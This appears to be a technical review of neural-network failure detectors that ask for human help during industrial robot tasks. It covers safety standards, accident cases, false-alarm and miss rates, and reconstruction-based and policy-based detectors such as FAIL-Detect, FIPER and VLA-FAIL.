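# Deep-learning failure detectors that call for human help during robot tasks: false alarms, missed failures and safety certification

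## The robot cell, its built-in safety functions and the place of a failure detector

A failure detector is software that monitors a robot and raises an alarm when its task appears to be failing or about to fail. Many recent detectors are neural networks, programs that engineers train on recorded examples rather than write rule by rule. After an alarm, the robot holds still and a person comes to check what went wrong. The robot's workplace already has equipment to protect people, most of it far simpler than a neural network. Whether a detector could share that protective work depends on how often it is wrong and what happens when it is.

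### Robots, cells and collaborative work

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its current edition appeared in February 2025, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator, usually an arm, with three or more programmable axes. A robot system is the robot plus the tool on its end, such as a gripper or a screwdriver, and a robot application is the robot system plus the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery.

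A robot cell is one or more of these applications plus the safeguards, the space they protect, and any nearby object that affects the risk. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes in its Technical Manual an accident in which a robot pinned a worker against such an object, a post that the accident report called a "safety pole".

The robotics industry uses "collaborative robot", or "cobot", to mean an arm light and slow enough to work beside people without a fence. ISO deliberately avoids the term. Its standard calls only applications collaborative, when the operator and the robot application share the same safeguarded space for at least part of the work. This makes sense because an arm that is safe with an empty gripper can be dangerous when it holds a blade. OSHA makes the same point about small robots, some with payloads of only 3 kilograms, which look harmless but can do very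 dangerous jobs.

### How a cell protects people

The oldest way to protect people from a robot is to keep them out of its cell. Fences block entry, gates stop the robot when somebody opens them, and light curtains or laser scanners stop it when somebody steps through. The machine's safety functions, meaning those intended to prevent or reduce a risk to people, support these devices.

A person triggers the emergency stop, normally by hitting a red button, and it halts all hazardous machine functions. A safeguard triggers the protective stop, which halts the hazardous motion covered by that safeguard and allows work to resume afterwards. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires both in every cell, with the emergency stop independent of the protective stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists two more safety functions that matter during set-up and repair. An enabling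 device is a switch that the worker must keep half-pressed for the robot to move, and reduced speed limits motion to 250 millimetres per second. The 2025 edition of the standards also calls for a "normal stop" for times such as the end of a shift, partly because people had been misusing the emergency stop for that purpose.

Where people and robots share space, designers rely mostly on two further methods. Under speed and separation monitoring, a sensor detects an approaching worker, and the robot slows down and then stops before the worker can reach the hazard. It may start again once everyone has left. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only too weakly to injure them. Designers either build an arm that carries little energy or put force sensing in the joints and stop the arm when it meets resistance. The limits differ for a body part that the robot pushes and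 one that it clamps against a fixture, since a clamped hand cannot get away. Many cells combine the two methods, running fast when nobody is near and slowing to a speed at which a bump is tolerable when someone approaches.

None of these functions measures whether the task is going well. A light curtain responds to a person and a force limit responds to resistance, so a robot could put every screw in crooked for an entire shift without triggering either. A failure detector is meant to catch this kind of error.

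### When a task failure becomes a hazard

A task failure is a bad outcome for the work, such as a dropped part or a cross-threaded screw (one that went in at an angle and cut across the thread). A hazard is a potential source of harm to a person, and the two overlap less than one might expect.

Whether a dropped part is dangerous depends on the part. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) contrasts a small, harmful object, a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, a box of paper tissues. If the gripper drops the tissues, someone has to pick them up, but dropping the bolt over a worker's forearm causes a burn. A cross-threaded screw normally ruins a housing and wastes a few minutes. It becomes a hazard if the driver keeps turning until something breaks, and OSHA lists power screwdrivers and nut runners among the tools whose failure can throw parts at people.

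The worst cases tend to start with more mundane problems. On 18 June 2016 an assembly line stopped at a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. According to the US Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), four workers went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed one of them, Regina Elsea, a temporary worker aged 20. The US Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* records that the company later pleaded guilty to a charge related to her death and that a court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution. OSHA describes a similar accident in which a service worker wiped a dirty light-beam reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it signalled the robot to resume, and the arm struck the worker.

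In both accidents the original fault threatened only production, and the danger came when a person went in to fix it while the machine could still start. The same risk applies to any detector that calls for human help, because each alarm, even a false one, may send somebody towards the robot. OSHA also notes that pressure to restart a stopped line leads people to skip steps and overlook where their colleagues are standing.

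A hazard can also arise while the task succeeds. In *HRIBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots working with people, a robot's policy (the program that turns what the robot senses into its next actions) could reach its goal and still break safety requirements. When a person interrupted the robot, policies frequently carried on with the original plan and came unsafely close to the person.

Injury records give some sense of scale, but they rarely show whether a task had failed first. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. An object or piece of equipment struck the worker in 27.9% of them, and caught or compressed the worker in 13.4%. Claims per year fell by about half over the period. The researchers coded 75.7% as collaborative work, but that category included assembly, material handling and welding, so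 we probably can't learn much about fenceless arms from the figure. For serious injuries, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in US reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54, and the typical injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

### From sensor to restart

*Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector simple enough to follow step by step. A person hands a cup to a robot arm, which sets it down on another object and later hands it back. A camera films the scene while the robot logs its joint torques and gripper position.

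Software cuts the video into clips of 32 frames, each a little over two seconds long. One neural network converts each clip into 768 numbers, and the software adds the robot's own readings to them. A second network, called an autoencoder, compresses all these numbers into a smaller set and then tries to rebuild the originals. Because it was trained only on normal runs, it rebuilds normal clips well and unusual ones badly. The size of the rebuilding error is the failure score, a number that the detector computes at each moment and that should rise when failure is more likely. The detector flags the clip when the score passes a fixed value, called the threshold.

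The detector is trained on normal runs because recorded failures are scarce. Six people performed the task twelve times each, and the resulting 72 recordings contained 17 failures, including dropped cups, collisions and a stranger walking into the scene. When the arm strained against its joint limits, the score showed it more clearly with joint readings than with video alone. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the threshold for each sequence by trying every value and keeping the one that best matched the known answers, which a factory cannot do for a run still in progress.

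Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a scene is, which *EqC* (2026) distinguishes from failure. A capable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, and calling a person then is pointless and disruptive. Runs in ordinary-looking conditions, meanwhile, often fail because a grip slips or something blocks the camera's view.

The cup experiment ends when the detector raises a flag. In a working cell, the robot would then hold its position and someone would decide what to do. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists the usual responses to a detected failure: replan the motion, try again differently, retreat to a safe position, switch to another skill, or ask a human. A person who is called looks at the scene, perhaps frees the part, and restarts the work or abandons the attempt. Unless the detector counts as a safeguard, the robot's hold is an ordinary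 program pause, not a protective stop, so anyone reaching in depends on the cell's other safety functions.

### What a neural network learns, and why nobody can list its errors

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the difference. Nobody writes down what a slipping grasp looks like, so the network relies on whatever pattern separated the training examples, which may not be the one its makers intended.

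An engineer can list the ways a light curtain might fail (a dead emitter, a broken wire, a relay contact welded shut) and add a check for each. A neural network can give a wrong answer even when all its hardware works, because the input differs from the training examples in a way that nobody thought to list.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) evaluates its detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On one set of simulated tasks, every detector reached 1.00. On a physical robot, the best detector fixed in advance reached 0.84, with an uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.00.

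The robot had supplied at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of the other, with 8 successes. To test whether this shortage of data explained the lower scores on the robot, the researchers cut the simulated data to the same size. One type of detector still scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in simulation, against 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot's two tasks. They traced the difference to how much of each failure was recorded. In simulation, a failed attempt runs until time is up, so about 65% of its frames come after things have gone wrong. The robot's operator sensibly stopped failing attempts early, which left only 9 to 14%, or about two seconds. A list of component faults would be unlikely to include an operator stopping the robot promptly.

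### The four outcomes and their rates

Testers usually judge a detector on each rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. The rollout either succeeds or fails, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. The invented counts below cover 200 rollouts, 20 of which fail.

| | Rollout fails | Rollout succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm: 16 | False alarm: 18 |
| No alarm | Miss: 4 | Correct silence: 162 |

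The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 18 out of 180, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of failed rollouts without an alarm, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that occur in failed rollouts, here 16 out of 34, or 47%. The person who answers the alarms experiences precision most directly. Precision depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the detector.

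Plain accuracy, the share of rollouts judged correctly, is a poor guide when failures are rare. The detector in the table judges 178 of 200 rollouts correctly, or 89%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore reports balanced accuracy on imbalanced test sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on failed rollouts and its accuracy on successful ones. It is 85% for the detector in the table and 50% for one that never raises an alarm.

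The same work counts an alarm as correct if it comes at any point in a failed rollout, even after the cup has hit the floor. It therefore also reports detection time, which is when the detector first warns. When timing matters, a late alarm should count as a miss.

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing how each rollout really ended. The label often comes from the robot's own success check, and *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines what happens when that check reports success on a failed attempt. The study used the simulator's internal state to determine the true outcome. A factory has no such source, so some misses may go uncounted and the measured miss rate may be too low.

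### Three jobs for a detector

A failure detector's modest job is to save production time. If a robot has already lost its part, stopping it early avoids wasting the rest of the cycle. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms by whether acting on them lowers the expected cost of completing the task, given how often the robot fails and the cost of each intervention. Errors in this role waste minutes and produce scrap. Similarly, in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) describe a network that predicts how much a cell's safety functions will slow the robot down, which planners can use to schedule work. A wrong prediction delays the schedule but does not affect the safety functions.

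A detector may also call an operator for help, which is the main subject here. Its errors then affect the operator as well as output. Too many false alarms waste the operator's time, while a missed failure leaves the robot working on a task that has already gone wrong. The detector also has to call while the operator can still rescue the attempt.

Protecting people requires far stronger evidence, because a miss can lead to an injury. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes doing this with neural networks that estimate a person's pose from stereo cameras and predict the next movements, with margins for uncertainty and a check for unfamiliar inputs. Methods that can pass certification today assume worst-case human motion at all times, which makes them slow and very cautious, but an engineer can examine that assumption. The usual target for collaborative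 applications, performance level d, requires an average probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. An experiment with 17 failures in 72 recordings is far too small to show that a detector meets this target.

Better statistics would not remove a more basic difficulty. Unlike the networks in that proposal, which track the person, a failure detector tracks the task. A robot can endanger someone while doing its job correctly, so even a detector that caught every task failure would leave some hazards uncovered. The cell would still need its protective stop and its limits on speed and force.

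## Detectors that learn what normal sensor signals look like

The detector in the cup-handing experiment is an anomaly detector, which learns from normal runs and raises an alarm when new readings don't fit. This approach can catch only failures that make the readings unusual.

### What the sensors measure

A robot arm produces many useful readings without extra equipment. Each joint has an encoder that measures position and a sensor that measures motor current, which rises when the joint works harder. Many arms also have a force-torque sensor near the tool, which measures how hard the tool pushes and twists. When a robot drives a screw properly, the torque stays low until the head reaches the surface, then climbs. If the screw goes in crooked, the torque usually climbs too soon.

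Cameras can reveal problems that involve no contact, such as a part lying beside its fixture. But most pixels in an image have nothing to do with the task, and many change when somebody walks past or the light shifts. Designers can reduce this problem by first having another network condense the image to a few hundred numbers, as in the cup experiment.

### Compressing and rebuilding the signal

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the sensor readings and a decoder that rebuilds them. In *Leakage-Aware Retrofit Monitoring for Collaborative Robot Anomaly Detection*, Aggogeri, Miatliuk and Pellegrini (2026) tested one that compresses 31 numbers to four. Four numbers can't hold every possible combination of 31, so the network learns to use regularities in normal work, such as torque and motor current rising together. When a reading breaks those regularities, the decoder rebuilds it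 badly.

Before any of this, software puts the signals on a common scale. It subtracts each signal's average and divides by its standard deviation, which measures its usual spread, so that newtons and amperes count equally. A value of 3 then means three standard deviations above average. If x₁ to xₙ are the scaled readings and r₁ to rₙ are the rebuilt ones, the failure score is the average squared difference:

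score = [(x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (xₙ − rₙ)²] / n

The invented figures below show two moments in a screwdriving task.

| Signal | Normal screw: measured | Normal screw: rebuilt | Crooked screw: measured | Crooked screw: rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward force | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Torque | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Motor current | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The normal screw scores (0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) / 3, or about 0.007. The crooked one scores (0.2² + 2² + 0.8²) / 3, or 1.56, mostly because of the torque. With a threshold of 0.5, only the crooked screw raises an alarm.

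Averaging can also hide a failure. Suppose the detector monitored 30 signals instead of three and rebuilt the other 27 perfectly. The same crooked screw would then score 4.68 / 30, or 0.156, and no alarm would sound. Giving each signal its own threshold avoids this but creates 30 chances for a false alarm.

### Predicting the next reading, or its probability

A torque that is normal at the end of driving a screw suggests a fault at the start, but an autoencoder that looks at single moments can't distinguish the two cases. One remedy is to give it a longer stretch of signal, and another is to train a network to predict the next reading from the previous ones and use the prediction error as the failure score. If the last three torque readings are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the network predicts 0.7, a reading of 1.3 gives a squared error of 0.36, even if 1.3 would be normal three seconds later.

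*Multimodal Prediction-Based Robot Abnormal Movement Identification Under Variable Time-length Experiences* (2022) applies this approach to robots that work with people. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier readings. A possible weakness is that faulty readings soon become part of the history the network uses to predict, so a fault that develops slowly may never produce a large prediction error.

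Both methods treat an error of a given size alike wherever it occurs, although some phases of a task are naturally rougher than others. A third group of detectors therefore estimates how probable each reading is. If the network expects a value μ with standard deviation σ, and the readings follow a bell curve, the score is (apart from a constant)

score = ½ × ((x − μ) / σ)² + ln σ

A force reading 2 newtons away from its expected value scores 8 − 0.7, or 7.3, if σ is 0.5 newtons, as it might be while the arm moves through free air. The same deviation scores only 0.1 + 1.4, or 1.5, if σ is 4 newtons, as it might be while the tool presses on a part.

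Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, combined an LSTM with a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input to a probability distribution rather than to fixed numbers. Their network reconstructs the expected range of values for several sensors together. *A real-time anomaly detection method for robots* (2025) argues that such networks often assume the data follow a bell curve, which may not be true of real, noisy robot data, and that they struggle when there are few signals to compress.

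A normalizing flow avoids the bell-curve assumption about the data. It learns a reversible transformation from the complicated readings x to simple, bell-shaped numbers z, and the probability follows from

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term accounts for stretching. If the transformation spreads a small range of readings over twice the width, the probability density of the original readings is twice that of the transformed ones. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow to check in real time whether the robot's state and the object's movement still fit the task. The paper pairs this monitor with vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In experiments on a physical robot, the monitor helped these models adapt.

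### Cabling, screwing and polishing

In September 2025 researchers published an unusually detailed test of whether one type of detector could work for very different industrial tasks. The tasks were plugging in cables, driving screws and polishing. Each used a different control method, either a learned policy, one that moved the arm to set positions, or one that let the arm give way under pressure like a spring. The team recorded more than 330 demonstrations across the three tasks, with at least four kinds of failure in each task.

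The detector was a variational autoencoder trained only on normal runs. Depending on the task, its inputs included forces, positions, velocities and gripper readings. It raised a flag if any value in a window of readings passed the threshold for that signal, and the robot then stopped immediately. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) measured per window rather than per attempt.

| Task | Failure | AUROC |
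|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Person disturbs the robot | 1.00 |
| Cabling | Plug missing | 0.99 |
| Cabling | Plug misaligned, or wrong plug | 0.98 |
| Cabling | Wrong target position | 0.78 |
| Screwing | Screwdriver misaligned, or hole obstructed | 0.96–0.97 |
| Screwing | Thread missing | 0.84 |
| Screwing | Screw missing | 0.52 |
| Polishing | Person disturbs the robot | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Defect in the part | 0.71 |
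| Polishing | Part misplaced | 0.37 |
| Polishing | Unusual surface roughness | 0.14–0.27 |

The values below 0.5 are worse than guessing. A window from a badly placed part usually scored lower than one from a normal run, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged most normal windows.

The researchers explain the pattern mainly by how much a failure changes the force readings compared with their normal variation. In cabling, the force ranged over about 7 newtons in a normal run. When the plug was missing, there was almost no force, and the detector caught the failure easily. In polishing, the force ranged over 28 newtons both in normal runs and when a part was misplaced, so the detector had little to find in the force signal.

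This explanation is probably right for polishing, but it can't account for all the results. When the screw was missing, the average force range fell from 37 to 27 newtons, yet the detector did little better than chance. A person knocking the robot hardly changed the average range because the knock was so short, but the detector found it in both tasks where the researchers tried it. Detection evidently depends on the shape and timing of a disturbance as well as its size.

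The team compared designs on the hardest cabling failure, the wrong target position. The variational autoencoder beat a plain one and a version with convolutional layers, which scan the signal for short local patterns. A narrower autoencoder did about as well and gave steadier results. The AUROC was 0.78 with windows of 500 readings but below 0.4 with windows of 50 or 100. With more training data, the AUROC rose from 0.73 with two demonstrations to 0.86 with ten, then fell to 0.78 with twenty, perhaps because the extra runs were more varied and so widened what counted as normal.

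A high AUROC did not guarantee useful alarms either. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies caught, and it reaches 1 only if both are perfect. When a person disturbed the cabling robot, F1 was 0.99 with the best possible threshold but only 0.54 with the threshold the researchers had set from normal runs alone. When the detector ran live, small changes in the robot's starting position caused false alarms. The researchers also could not work out what had gone wrong from the badly rebuilt signal. A displaced part, for instance, often disturbed signals other than position, so the person who answers the alarm would still have to find the cause.

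### Earlier tests with collaborative robots

In *A Modular Deep Learning Architecture for Anomaly Detection in HRI*, Sóti, Mamaev and Hein (2020) combined an autoencoder with a network that models sequences. They tested the system while ten people worked with a collaborative robot, with input from proximity sensors and a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light. They concluded that it reliably detected the most common anomalies, which were irregular interactions and misplaced objects.

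Their system also kept training during use, because people change how they work. This should reduce false alarms after a harmless change, but such a system could also learn to classify a slowly developing fault as normal.

*Comparison of deep learning-based methods in multimodal anomaly detection* (Yang, Yan and Wu, 2021) compares six detectors on a job in which a person and a robot put together kits of parts. The researchers divided the job into six robot skills. Every detector learned from normal runs only and used a threshold fixed in advance. The inputs were force, torque, velocity, touch and the arm's movement. The best detector combined an LSTM with DAGMM, a method that compresses the readings and models the compressed values as a mixture of bell curves. The researchers noted that it is difficult to choose one model for all collaborative tasks, and results from one kitting job don't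 show which model would work best across them.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Based Condition Monitoring of Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2024) describes a test on a UR5e, a Universal Robots arm. The researchers wanted to detect mechanical wear early. They imitated it by fixing weights of 150 to 750 grams to the arm and, in other runs, by attaching a small vibrator to the elbow and running it at half or full speed. Each recording lasted about three minutes. The signals looked the same to the eye with and without the weights, probably because the robot's controller quickly corrects any deviation.

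The team selected 30 of the 93 recorded variables. They left out joint temperature because it rose during the day's experiments, so a network could have used it to tell the recordings apart without learning anything about weights. They trained three types of autoencoder on the normal recordings and used the Mahalanobis distance as the failure score. It measures how far a set of reconstruction errors lies from the normal ones, allowing for how the errors usually vary together. All three networks achieved more than 93% accuracy and an F1 above 96% on the anomalous cases.

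Those figures don't measure false alarms, because the weight or the vibration was present throughout each anomalous recording. A detector that flagged every moment would have scored 100% on both measures. The normal recordings mostly stayed below the threshold, but the networks had been trained on those same recordings.

Graabaek, Ancker and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *An Experimental Comparison of Anomaly Detection Methods for Collaborative Robot Manipulators*. TuLAUT, an online collection of machine-learning datasets, lists 600 normal runs and 80 disturbed ones in their recordings. According to the 2024 study's summary, they compared fifteen methods on a pick-and-place task while pushing joints, twisting the tool, dropping the object or changing its weight. Many methods were highly accurate at first. Accuracy fell when the program took a new branch, the robot's path varied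 between runs, or the robot touched its surroundings on purpose, all of which are routine in assembly work.

### Why there are so few failures to learn from

Industrial robots run for tens of thousands of hours on average before they break down, according to the 2024 study. Dropped parts and crooked screws are more common but still infrequent, because a production line that produced them often would soon be fixed or shut down. Researchers therefore usually have to create their own examples of faults. Some have ground a groove into a motor bearing or fitted worn-out gears, but this is expensive, and an artificial fault may not behave like a real one.

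This shortage also makes detectors hard to test, because thousands of readings may come from only a handful of events. Aggogeri and colleagues used a recording of a UR3e, a smaller Universal Robots arm, with eight episodes of deliberately altered joint speed. They trained on the first four, adjusted settings on the next two and tested on the last two. Their autoencoder, which had learned only from normal data, reached an AUROC of 0.69 and raised no lasting alarm in either test episode. Such an alarm required five suspicious windows in a row, each about ten seconds long.

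A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did much better after training on labelled anomalies. It caught both episodes, confirming each about 40 seconds after the first suspicious window. But when the researchers repeated the exercise on three earlier episodes, it missed one completely. The results suggest that training on examples of the actual problem helps a lot, and that catching two episodes is weak evidence of reliability. Aggogeri and colleagues tried only one version of each network, so the comparison doesn't prove that autoencoders are worse in general.

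They also showed that a test can easily overstate a detector's performance. When they shuffled the windows at random, pieces of the same episode landed in both the training and the test data. The random forest's raw score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 on the shuffled test, compared with 0.50 on new episodes. Not all of this gap comes from the overlap, because the shuffled test also had a different mix of normal and anomalous windows.

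Engineers can get examples more cheaply through fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a signal, often in a simulator, and recording what the robot does. In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications* (2025), Ma, Patel and colleagues simulated an arm that welds or drills near two human hands. In each run, they added either a constant error (bias) or random noise to the readings from one joint's position sensor. The software recorded a safety violation whenever the tool came within 20 centimetres of a hand.

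They ran 50 trials of each fault type for each task. The bias runs contained 26,865 samples with an active fault and 2,494 samples with a safety violation. The noise runs contained about as many faulty samples but no safety violations. A biased reading often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly. Noise usually stopped the software from planning a path until the noise ended, so the robot stood still for a while or skipped a step, such as drilling a hole. Noise could therefore spoil the work without bringing the tool close to anyone's hand.

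A simulator can produce thousands of labelled examples like these without risking injury, and engineers can vary the timing and strength of each fault. Fault injection is therefore useful for finding which faults a detector misses. It can't show how often such faults occur in a real cell, and it covers only faults that somebody thought to inject. Some injected faults are also crude. The 2024 study describes earlier work in which researchers imitated a motor or gear fault by raising the recorded torque by 10%. Real wear may produce a very different signal, and changing a finished recording can't show how the robot would have reacted.

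Recordings from real workshops have realistic surroundings but may lack the failures a detector needs to catch. AI4Europe's *RoHuCAD* is a public dataset in which a robot arm and a mobile robot help three people assemble electronic devices. It has two eight-minute recordings from three cameras, along with the robots' positions. The labelled events include squatting, waving, looking at a phone and standing with one's back to a moving robot, which may help engineers build networks that detect people in the cell. None of the labels marks a dropped part or a failed assembly step, so developers can't use the dataset to measure a failure detector's miss rate. They could still use the normal assembly work to measure how often a detector reacts to people simply moving about.

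### Anomalies that are not failures

An anomaly is a departure from what the detector learned as normal, and it isn't necessarily a failure. In the UR5e test, the detectors flagged a 150-gram weight on the arm as an anomaly, but nothing failed, since the robot was only moving through six points in the air with no task to complete.

In a factory, the most common cause of a harmless anomaly is probably a change of job. *Anomaly Detection and Concept Drift Adaptation for Dynamic Systems* notes that a collaborative robot may run two or three programs in a single day, so a new pattern in the data may only reflect a new task. The 2024 study compares the tool's path with stored paths. If the path matches a known job, the software loads the detector trained for that job. If there is no match, it alerts the maintenance operator. This handles a change of program, but a new batch of slightly stiffer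 cables might still set off the alarm, because the tool would follow the same path as before.

Failures can also look normal, as missing screws and badly placed parts did in the 2025 experiment. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy when failed runs score no higher than good ones. It is better to add a sensor that can detect the problem, such as a camera that checks whether there is a screw on the driver.

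Many of these studies labelled only the disturbances, not how each task ended, so their data can't show the false-alarm and miss rates that matter to the operator.

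## Detectors that read the robot's own control network

When engineers program an arm's movements by hand, a detector can use only sensor readings. A learned policy is a neural network, so a detector can read the camera images and joint positions that go in, the numbers the network computes internally (its activations), and the movements it plans. Researchers who build such detectors also tend to label each rollout by whether the task succeeded, so their tests give false-alarm and miss rates. Almost all of these tests took place in simulators or laboratories, with nobody working beside the robot.

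Most of the policies learned a task by imitating demonstrations that people recorded. At each decision, the policy plans an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The robot carries out the first few, discards the rest and plans again from a new image. Many policies produce a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so the same image can lead to different plans. This technique is called diffusion or, in a newer form, flow matching.

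Nearly all the detectors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out successful rollouts to aim for a chosen false-alarm rate. That target affects the results, because the same detector will catch more failures with a 25% target than with a 5% target.

### Distance from familiar observations

The simplest approach, carried over from the autoencoders, is to learn what successful work looks like and measure how far the current situation departs from it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied this to learned policies in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, using a framework called FAIL-Detect. They avoided training on failures because nobody could be sure of having collected every kind. A single policy for placing a square nut on a peg sometimes dropped the nut early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted in several different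 ways.

FAIL-Detect starts with the policy's own image encoder, which condenses the camera views to a list of numbers, and adds the robot's joint and gripper readings. For a towel-folding task the list had 4,176 entries. A second network then learns to turn the observations in successful demonstrations into random noise. If O is an observation and Z is a sample of bell-shaped noise, the network f learns the direction from one to the other, Z − O. In use, it takes a single step from the new observation:

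Z′ = O + f(O)

score = the sum of the squares of all the numbers in Z′

The network should map a familiar observation to ordinary noise values, which are mostly small. It tends to map an unfamiliar one to values further from zero, because it never learned how to map it. If the noise had only two values, (0.5, −1) would score 0.5² + (−1)² = 1.25, and (3, −4) would score 3² + (−4)² = 25.

Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and on two tasks for a pair of physical arms, folding a towel and wiping up a spill, with a false-alarm target of 5%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots when the best score was chosen for each setting. These averages somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since a user would have to pick one score in advance. The noise-based score was the most dependable, ranking among the top three in 11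 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the robots.

It also ran faster, taking about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, an earlier method, took 1.45 seconds on the same graphics processor. STAC spends most of that time drawing 256 plans from the policy at each step, and then measures how far they have shifted from the previous batch.

The physical tests were small, with 20 to 50 rollouts per setting, but they showed a weakness in using unfamiliarity as a warning. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it, or swapped the white cleaning towel for a green one. With thresholds set under the usual conditions, most of the scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt. Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky and arguably deserved a flag, though an operator who found the towel properly folded might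 still consider it a false alarm. The researchers also found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

### Disagreement between plans

A policy can often handle something unfamiliar, such as a green towel, and its plans may show whether it is doing so. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the plans are scattered.

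To detect unfamiliar situations, FIPER feeds the policy's condensed observations to two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy the first one's outputs on successful rollouts. It copies them well on observations like those it trained on and badly on others, so a larger gap between the two outputs indicates a less familiar observation.

For the plans, FIPER draws a batch of action chunks from the same observation, between 30 and 256 of them depending on the task. Simple spread would be a poor measure of uncertainty, because a robot may have two perfectly good ways round an obstacle. FIPER instead divides the space around the gripper into cells, counts how many plans put the gripper in each cell at a given future moment, and computes the entropy:

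entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of plans in the first cell, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If half of 32 plans go left and half go right, the entropy is 1, however far apart the two routes are. If the plans scatter evenly over eight cells, it is 3. FIPER adds up the entropies for every moment in the chunk. It then sums both the entropy and the novelty score over a window of recent steps, so that one odd step doesn't set off the alarm.

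The detector needs only a few successful rollouts and no failed ones. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each physical task. The table shows FIPER's error rates, averaged over thresholds set to target false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%.

| Task | Setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes | Simulation | 25% | 43% |
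| Stacking blocks | Simulation | 16% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | Simulation | 2% | 56% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | Robot | 0% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair under a table | Robot | 0% | 7% |

FIPER caught 92% of failures on average but flagged about 35% of successful rollouts, several times more than the target. One reason is that many test rollouts used blocks, ropes or starting positions unlike those in the calibration set. Another is that the researchers reported results for the type of threshold that gave the best mix of accuracy and early warning, which does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. With a stricter type, FIPER flagged 16% of successes and caught 72% of failures. The robot figures come from 20 test rollouts per task, and half of the pretzel attempts succeeded, so the 30% figure is based on ten rollouts.

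When Römer and colleagues let either signal trigger the alarm instead of requiring both, at the same thresholds, the detector caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs. They caution that even FIPER's overall balanced accuracy of 78% may be too low for a robot on an assembly line, where failures need prompt and reliable detection and false alarms are costly.

Drawing dozens of plans at every step is practical for a small policy but much less so for a VLA with billions of parameters. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA-FAIL* that drawing 32 plans per step was too slow for real-time control with such models, even on a powerful graphics card. Their detector uses only plans the robot has to make anyway.

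Consecutive plans overlap in time. If the policy plans 20 movements and the robot carries out ten, the unused ten describe the same moments as the first ten of the next plan. VLA-FAIL compares the two sets of gripper positions along each axis:

disagreement = average gap between old and new positions / distance covered by the new plan

If the old plan put the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres and the new one puts it at 14, 13 and 12, the gaps are 4, 2 and 0 centimetres, which average 2. Dividing that average by the 2 centimetres the new plan covers gives a disagreement of 1. This division makes a gap count for more during slow, precise work.

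Successful policies also replan now and then, so VLA-FAIL smooths the disagreements over time. Each new score is 0.9 times the previous score plus 0.1 times the latest disagreement. Starting from zero, a single disagreement of 1 raises the score to only 0.1 and ten in a row raise it to 0.65, so the alarm comes later than it would without smoothing.

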